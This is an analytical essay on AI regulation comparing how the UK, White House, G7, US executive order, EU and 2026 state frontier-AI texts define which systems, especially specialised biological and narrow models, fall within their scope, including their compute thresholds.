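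The UK test is whether a system has dangerous capabilities. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* names AlphaFold as an example of a biological design tool and warns that someone could exploit such tools to design toxins. But the warning covers the whole group, and a program that only predicts shapes is among the less worrying of them. The large protein model is more likely to qualify, because it can design proteins and the government gave bioengineering models as its example. Its training compute does not help determine whether it qualifies.

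The image generator is out of scope because its best-known danger is convincing false pictures, and the UK government left misinformation to other forums. The Declaration might cover the generator, since fake images can do harm and the text refers to narrow AI that could "cause harm".

Some results in that column would change under the White House text of September 2023, which compares each new model with the same company's most advanced one. A better image generator would be in scope for Stability, a signatory best known for image generators, but probably not for a company whose best model was a chatbot.

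### Where hazard enters each text

The molecule generator and the flaw finder are the two specialised systems in the table that are assumed to be dangerous, and only the UK documents clearly cover them. The image generator has little to do with weapons, yet the White House and G7 texts both cover it. The large protein model is the only system without a definite answer in any column, although biosecurity specialists had been writing about such models for months.

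These results follow from the order of the steps in each text. Under the White House commitments, the G7 code and the EU AI Act, developers have to test a model for weapons risks only once it counts as leading or, in the EU's case, as both general-purpose and leading. The developer of a specialised system that fails this first step never has to test for them.

The US order's definition makes hazard only one of five conditions, but its lower threshold bypasses those conditions for systems trained on biological sequences, treating a large amount of such training as a rough sign of danger. Only the UK diagram brings a specialised system into scope for a dangerous capability alone.

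A specialised system can also come under some of these texts indirectly, when a general model uses it as a tool. The White House and the G7 both listed "the effects of system interaction and tool use" as a subject for testing. If a company released a chatbot more powerful than GPT-4 that could run a protein design program, its testers should have examined what the two could do together. The US order also asked for the results of tests on how a model uses "software or tools". These provisions do not cover a skilled person who runs the design program directly.

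Another example is a general large language model fine-tuned until it is good mainly at designing toxins. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model in this way takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the company that made the tool dangerous would usually have no duties under these rules, though the original provider would still have its own.

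### Opposite uses of 10^23 operations

The US order and the EU guidelines both use the number 10^23, but with opposite effects. The White House used it to bring specialised biological models into a reporting system designed for general models, while the European Commission used it as one sign that a model is general.

Suppose one company trains a protein model with 10^24 operations, and another uses the same amount to train a language model on web text. In the United States, the protein model probably had to be reported because it used ten times the threshold for biological data. The language model did not have to be, since it used only a hundredth of the general threshold. In the EU, the language model probably counts as general-purpose. The protein model has more than enough compute to qualify but does not generate language, so it is probably exempt from the general-purpose rules.

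A threshold of 10^23 operations selected only the very largest biological models but excluded only small language models, because language models generally use far more compute. When the order appeared, Epoch AI knew of only one biological model above that level, while GPT-4 had reportedly used about 200 times as much.

The European Commission based its figure on the roughly 10^23 operations that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters, the size mentioned in recital 98. By the usual rule of thumb, that means training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

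The US order gives no reason for choosing 10^23. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that the Commission took the number from the order, and the Commission's consultation draft used 10^22, so the match is probably a coincidence.

Both authorities also treated their figures as provisional. The order's thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined better conditions. The Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and said it might use benchmarks in future. Neither authority claimed that a model becomes dangerous, or general, at 10^23 operations. A reference to the number as a standard for AI regulation is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two rules is meant.

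### How far the UK wording stood out

In 2023, the UK government named narrow AI as a class in order to include some of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* and the European Parliament's June position also mentioned narrow models, but did so to exclude them.

The government included dangerous specialised systems because it selected types of AI "based on the risks they may pose", which made it hard to justify excluding a dangerous system for being specialised. The White House and the G7 started from the leading products of the day and added a list of risks afterwards.

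The UK wording was not binding, however. The US order did not mention narrow AI as a class, but under the stronger reading of its threshold, it legally required companies that trained large biological models to tell the government about them. That requirement was short-lived and may have applied to only one known American model, ESM3. Even so, no other text of 2023 required as much of a specialised system on the grounds of a possible link to weapons.

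If "including" is read broadly, the G7 code asked developers of leading specialised systems to test them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the UK documents never did. The UK documents were the most explicit about narrow AI, but the US order had more legal force and the G7 code arguably asked developers to do more.

### Explanations for the differences

One possible explanation for the difference in scope is that different groups took part in writing each text. Their participation is fairly well documented. The White House negotiated with seven companies, while the UK consulted companies, other governments and civil society groups. But their influence on the scope is inferred, and there is evidence against it. Google was involved in both processes and owned AlphaFold 2, yet the White House text leaves out most narrow systems and the UK's includes some.

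The US government's role is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. Between 30 October and 1 November 2023, it issued the executive order, joined the G7 leaders in endorsing the code and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. These three texts have different scope rules. If the Biden administration had held a firm view on specialised systems, one would expect all three to reflect it.

Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the White House commitments, and the wording supports this. The G7's item on cyber capabilities repeats the White House's almost word for word, including the remark about defensive uses, and the items on weapons are very similar. The G7 did not copy the scope clause, apparently because the drafters found it easier to share a list of hazards than a definition of the systems to test for them.

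Similar evidence undermines the idea that the UK included narrow AI to win over a wider group of countries. The UK had put narrow AI into its own documents by 25 September, before the negotiation over the Declaration, and no published source connects its inclusion to the wider group. CSIS lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Biosecurity was a natural common subject for the countries present. CSIS expected them to agree fairly easily on biological weapons because they were parties to the treaty that bans them, although Israel, which attended, is not a party.

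The events that prompted the texts are better documented. The G7 began its process in response to generative AI, and the EU institutions rewrote their draft law around general models after the release of ChatGPT. A G7 report of September 2023, as summarised by Bristows, listed intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, security and human rights as priority risks. Apart from security, these are mostly problems of chatbots and image generators. This explains why general models dominated all five texts, but not why the UK text and the US order made exceptions for some specialised systems. Neither document cites the toxic-molecule experiment that commentators often mentioned.

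Legal form probably explains more of the variation, though this is largely an inference. A voluntary pledge needs signatories, and Fist of CNAS thought it impractical to get them from the many makers of narrow systems, though the White House did not give that as its reason. The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to demand reports without anyone's agreement. In the EU, a mistake about scope can lead to a fine, so companies have a strong interest in a predictable definition. The UK could use a vague category because nothing depended on whether a system fell within it.

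The White House commitments fit this account least well. They were voluntary, so a broad scope would have imposed little on the companies, yet their scope was among the narrowest of the five. Perhaps companies are more careful about what they promise when they are publicly named.

The need for a boundary that is easy to check is documented for the EU only from 2025, when the European Commission wrote in its guidelines that conditions should be "simple to check", to limit the burden on the many developers who have to work out whether the rules apply to them. This is why it chose compute and types of output over a judgement about what each model can do. The EU legislators of 2023 may have had the same concern when they adopted a compute threshold. It is a reasonable guess that the US order's drafters also used numbers for this reason, since a company can calculate its training compute but may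 not know whether its protein model is dangerous.

Ease of checking cannot explain the White House or G7 clauses, because neither gives a way to measure whether a model is "more powerful" or "most advanced". The UK government admitted in its introduction that it was still working to identify where the frontier was. A law imposing duties on developers of dangerous narrow systems would need a reliable way to recognise those systems, and nobody had one in 2023.

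### Scope tests in the frontier AI laws of 2026

California's SB 53 combines a generality test with a compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which are nearly the same three conditions as in the European Parliament's working draft of April 2023. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act without a generality test, so it could cover any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's. Neither law has a lower threshold for biological data. SB 53 requires large developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk, the definition of which includes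 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, a specialised model that could help to make such a weapon is outside the law unless it also meets the generality test and the compute threshold.
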